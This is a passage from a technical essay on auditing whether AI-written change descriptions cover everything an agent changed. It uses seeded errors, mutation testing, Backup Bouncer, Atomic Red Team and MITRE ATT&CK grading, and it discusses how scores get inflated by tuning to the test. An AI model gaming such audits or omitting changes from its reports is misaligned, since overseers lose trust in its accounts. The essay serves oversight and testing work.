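The formula assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of a miss. This can be far from true, as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study of a monthly audit shows. In the audit, a language model searches the repository's documentation for outdated statements, of which the answer key had 47. A run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of them on average, and three runs together found 30. If every statement had had the same chance of discovery in every run, three runs would have found about 41. But some statements were consistently hard to find, and nine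 runs with three models all missed the same 12.

Detecting one seed 59 times out of 59 bounds the miss rate only for that seed in that task and leaves the rest of the channel untested. Twenty different seeds in 20 different tasks reveal more about the channel, and the auditor can then repeat the ones the description missed to see whether it always misses them. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) faces a similar problem, with hundreds of test changes for each pull request. It calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole pull requests, which avoids treating related changes as independent evidence.

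Repeated runs can be inexpensive. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 replays took 10 minutes and cost about $3.55, so 59 runs of that size would cost about $7, though longer tasks would cost more.

The seeds also need to appear among realistic changes. A description of a diff that contains only the seeded change will almost certainly mention it, because there is nothing else to describe. An auditor can take finished tasks from the project's history and add one seed to each. Adding all eight seeds to the same task would save time, but the description could then leave some out for lack of space. Seeds that test fixed rules can share a run as long as they don't push the diff past a size limit.

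### Error seeding and mutation testing

Software developers have long tested their inspections by planting known errors. If testers find 16 of 20 planted errors, one can assume they also found 80% of the real ones. If they found 24 real errors, the estimated total is 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30, which leaves six undiscovered.

This estimate is valid only if planted and real errors are equally hard to find. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi could check this because the test repository had 47 real outdated statements and 20 planted ones. Sonnet 5.5 found 80% of the planted statements but only 50% of the real ones. For an average run, error seeding would have given an estimate of about 29 real statements, far below the 47 in the key.

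The gap is notable because a language model had already found 22 of the 47 in an earlier audit, which should have made the real statements look easier. However, the results come from one person's repository, with three runs per model, and 11 of the 47 were borderline cases.

The planted errors varied greatly in difficulty. Across all nine runs, the models found these shares:

| Planted error | Found |
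|---|---|
| Wrong schedule for a cron job | 27 of 27 |
| Renamed identifier | 25 of 27 |
| Path to a file that doesn't exist | 43 of 54 |
| Changed governance rule | 7 of 9 |
| Wrong number of items | 26 of 36 |
| Wrong description of what a script does | 6 of 18 |
| Outdated deadline | 3 of 9 |

A directory listing or a second document contradicted most of the easy seeded changes. Using only these would overstate coverage, so an audit also needs seeds that a reader can recognize only by understanding the change.

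Hassanzadeh Aliabadi hid the planted edits by setting Git's skip-worktree flag on the files. That suits a test of documentation review, but in an audit of change descriptions, the flag would keep the planted edits out of the change record.

Mutation testing applies the same idea to a program's tests. A tool makes a small change to the code, called a mutant, and runs the tests. If any test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* used more than 56,000 mutants from 145 pull requests to three Python projects. The existing tests killed 58.6% of the mutants in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas.

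In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to written summaries. They had a model explain a program, changed the program's behavior, and had the model explain the new version in a fresh session. A person then compared the two explanations, and the model passed if the comparison revealed the change.

In one case, a change made a function return the last element of a heap instead of the smallest, and GPT-4 described both versions in the same words. Khatib and colleagues found two kinds of failure. Some summaries were too generic to include the changed detail. Others were false because they described what the code did before the change.

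On 12 programs that it had largely written itself, GPT-4 passed 76.5% of the tests with single functions but only 17.3% of those with multithreaded programs. On 50 short programs written by people, GPT-4 passed 49.3% of 150 tests and GPT-5.2 passed 85.3%. Both models are now old, and neither was given a diff, which would have shown where the change was. The percentages therefore don't apply to change descriptions, but the test design can be reused for them.

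The type of seed may also explain part of the higher score. In more than 48% of the cases that GPT-5.2 passed, it described the changed code as wrong, with words such as "bug" or "will crash". The mutants broke well-known algorithms, so they stood out. A new crontab entry or a different database address is usually valid and doesn't look like a mistake.

### Backup Bouncer

The closest precedent for an audit by channel comes from backups. A program can copy files' contents but lose their metadata, and the user may not notice until restoring the copy. Gray's *Backup Bouncer* describes a test suite that creates a disk image with known metadata, has a program copy it to a second image, and checks each kind of metadata separately. Users can also run the checks on a copy made another way.

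Gray (2007), in *ANN*, the message that announced the suite, gives results for three programs in the Mac OS X of the time. These are some of them:

| Metadata | rsync | tar | `cp -Rp` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic permissions | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Hard links | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Owner of a symlink | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Creation date | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Extended attributes of files | Lost | Lost | Kept |
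| Access control lists | Lost | Lost | Kept |

rsync and tar each failed 8 of the 15 main tests, and `cp` failed 4. That total would recommend `cp`, but someone who relies on hard links would be better off with rsync. A later version of the suite labels some of the results, as an example in Zmanda's *Mac OS X Extended Attributes Support* shows. It marks permissions and symlinks "Critical" and hard links "Important". An audit of change descriptions can use such labels to rank its results without combining them into one number.

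Gray also tested files with several kinds of metadata at once. Combinations matter for descriptions too, because a summarizer might report a new executable bit when it is a file's only change but omit it when the file also has new lines of code.

Whether a loss counts as a failure can be a matter of judgment. In *Re*, a reply to Gray's message, Uwe gives the example of a directory locked by its owner. If a backup program also locks its copy, the next backup may be unable to add new files there, so leaving out the lock could be the right choice. Auditing change descriptions involves the same kind of judgment, so the auditor should decide before the first run what a specific description of each seeded change has to contain.

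### Atomic Red Team and the ATT&CK scale

Security teams test their monitoring with small, known actions. Red Canary's *Atomic Red Team* describes its test library as mainly a way to check whether monitoring produces data that helps identify an attacker's behavior. Each test carries out one technique from ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains. One test takes less than five minutes, according to Red Canary's *Test your endpoint and identity security with open source tools*.

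Wiz's *Atomic Red Team Tutorial* describes the format. A test is a structured text file with the commands, their dependencies, the supported operating systems and the cleanup steps. A seed for an audit can use much the same format, with the expected description added:

```
channel:  scheduled jobs
route:    shell command
requires: cron
save:     crontab -l > before.txt
seed:     (cat before.txt; echo "0 3 29 2 * /bin/true kestrel-41") | crontab -
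check:    crontab -l | grep kestrel-41
expect:   the command, the account and the schedule
cleanup:  crontab before.txt
```

The seeded job runs `/bin/true`, which does nothing, and runs it only on February 29. Atomic tests are riskier because they imitate attacks. The documentation of *go-atomicredteam*, a program that runs them, warns that the tests can leave a system in an undesirable state and recommends using a test machine similar to the team's own computers.

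MITRE also tests commercial security products in its ATT&CK Evaluations, which replay the methods of known attacker groups step by step. For each step, it grades how much the product reported. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, explain the categories, which form a scale that also works for change descriptions:

| Category | What the product reports | Similar description of the nightly job |
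|---|---|---|
| Technique | The event is malicious, with its purpose and method | "cron will run `rotate-logs.sh` as `ana` every night at 2:00" |
| Tactic | The event is malicious, with its purpose | "Sets up automatic log rotation" |
| General | The event is malicious | "Updates system settings" |
| Telemetry | The event happened | A line in the record, but none in the description |
| None | Nothing | Nothing in either |

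The scale divides generic descriptions into two grades. "Sets up automatic log rotation" leaves out the schedule and the account, but a reader learns far more from it than from "updates system settings".

MITRE has changed its categories several times, so results from different years are hard to compare. According to Sophos, the 2025 round had no separate category for telemetry, and "None" included steps for which the product might have had data but gave no alert. An audit should separate steps with no data from steps with data but no alert, because they need different repairs.

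The evaluations also show that a summary score can hide misses. CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across all 20 steps of one round. According to Shen and colleagues, those steps consisted of 174 smaller ones, of which the product missed 22 and recorded another 88 without raising an alarm. It therefore raised an alarm for 64, or 37%. Similarly, a description could score 100% for mentioning every changed file while omitting half of the changes in those files.

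### Checking every description against its record

An audit measures how a summarizer performs on seeds. It can't show whether yesterday's description of a real task was complete. For that, a program has to reconcile the description with the raw record after each run and print the remainder, the recorded changes that no line accounts for:

1. Split the record into single changes, such as a hunk, a new file mode or a new symlink target, and number them.
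2. Have the summarizer attach to each sentence the numbers of the changes it describes.
3. Check that the numbers exist, and print the path with the old and new values next to the sentence.
4. Print every change whose number appears nowhere.

Automatic matching can reject a good description. "Visitors can now read data without logging in" describes the web shop's changed setting well, but a program that searches for `anonymous_read` and `true` would reject it because it contains neither. Printing the values beside the sentence lets a reader check whether the two fit, and notice if the model has attached the number to a vague description such as "updates the access configuration".

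For the sample description of the logging upgrade, the result could look like this:

```
Specific:      src/logger.js
Generic:       package-lock.json
               test/fixtures/sample.log.gz
Remainder:     scripts/rotate-logs.sh   mode 100644 -> 100755
               config/current.json      logging-3.4.json -> logging-3.8.json
Not recorded:  .git, ignored files, extended attributes,
               everything outside the repository
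```

The contents of the last entry come from the audit, because the remainder can't include changes that the Git diff lacks.

According to CodeRabbit's configuration reference, the information the service posts about each review includes skipped files by default. A second setting, off by default, adds details such as ignored files. A team can seed a change in a file that its path filters exclude to see which of the two lists the file appears in. Qodo's procedure for PR-Agent puts its list of "other modified files" in the prompt, so readers see those names only if the model includes them in its output.

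Both lists contain whole files that the tool left out before the model wrote anything, so neither would reveal the deleted authorization check in the web shop.

The reconciliation program also needs testing. An auditor can delete one sentence from a description that covers every recorded change, then check that the program lists the matching changes as undescribed. The auditor can also replace a specific sentence with a vague one to test whether the program or the reader detects the difference.

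### When the remainder is too long to read

A task that rebuilds an application might leave 1,240 recorded changes without a description. Suppose 1,200 are in build output, 36 are lockfile upgrades and 4 are something else. Few people would read the full list, and those 4 could be anywhere in it.

The program can print one line for the 1,200 files that match a fresh build, another for the 36 upgrades that match the registry, and the other 4 changes in full. Cutting the list at a fixed length would only create another size limit. A change belongs in a group only if it passed the check, so a hand-edited file in the build directory should appear separately. The auditor can test this by seeding such an edit.

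MITRE had a similar concern in its 2025 evaluation and says it shifted the emphasis toward alerts with enough context to act on, partly to reduce alert fatigue. But with grouping, a check that is too lenient hides changes in every run, and a reader who sees a long series of harmless remainders may stop opening them.

### What can make an audit misleading

An audit covers only the channels that somebody thought to list. Gray took the list for Backup Bouncer mainly from a blog post about the metadata on a Mac, and put a question mark after the word "all", apparently unsure that the list was complete. According to its documentation, the suite has no test for Finder aliases, a kind of shortcut on the Mac. It also tests only copies of whole directory trees, although copying a single file can lose other metadata.

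A team can find missing channels by tracing the agent's system calls during, say, ten normal jobs and assigning every lasting change to a channel on the list. Changes that fit none of the listed channels point to a channel that needs a seed. The trace misses changes on remote servers and channels that none of the jobs touched, so past incidents are a useful second source.

A new version of the model, the summarizer, Git or a vendor's exclusion list may make the audit results obsolete, even if the team's own settings stay the same. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 shows how large the effect can be, but an update can also make performance worse. The auditor should save every version number with the results and rerun the audit when one changes. Fixed-rule seeds need few enough resources to run every day, which also helps with hosted services that don't announce their updates.

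A score can also improve because someone adapted the tool to the test. According to Cyber Defense Magazine, MITRE lets vendors change their systems after the first test in an ATT&CK Evaluation. Shen and colleagues note that MITRE labels alerts that appear only because of such a change. Sophos advertises that it detected 100% of the attack activities in 2025, and explains in a footnote that this result came from the "Configuration Change" run. SecurityWeek reports that several vendors highlighted 100% rates in particular categories that year.

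Narrowing the test has the same effect on the score. Shoup (2008), in *preserving Mac OS X metadata in rsync backups and restores*, reported that his backup tool kept everything it was designed to keep, but he had limited the Backup Bouncer test for one group of file flags to the two that the tool supported. Because he disclosed this limit, which a bare "all tests passed" would have hidden, readers could judge the result.

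An audit is meant to improve the tool, so a team has to be able to act on its findings. Some repairs apply to every change in a channel. For example, a recorder that saves the crontab before and after each task captures any new job, whatever its name. Telling the model to mention files named `kestrel`, because a seed used that name, would raise the score without making the tool more useful. To distinguish general repairs from those that fit only the seeds, the auditor can keep some seeds secret from the people who adjust the summarizer, use new names and values each time, and publish the first result along with the later one.
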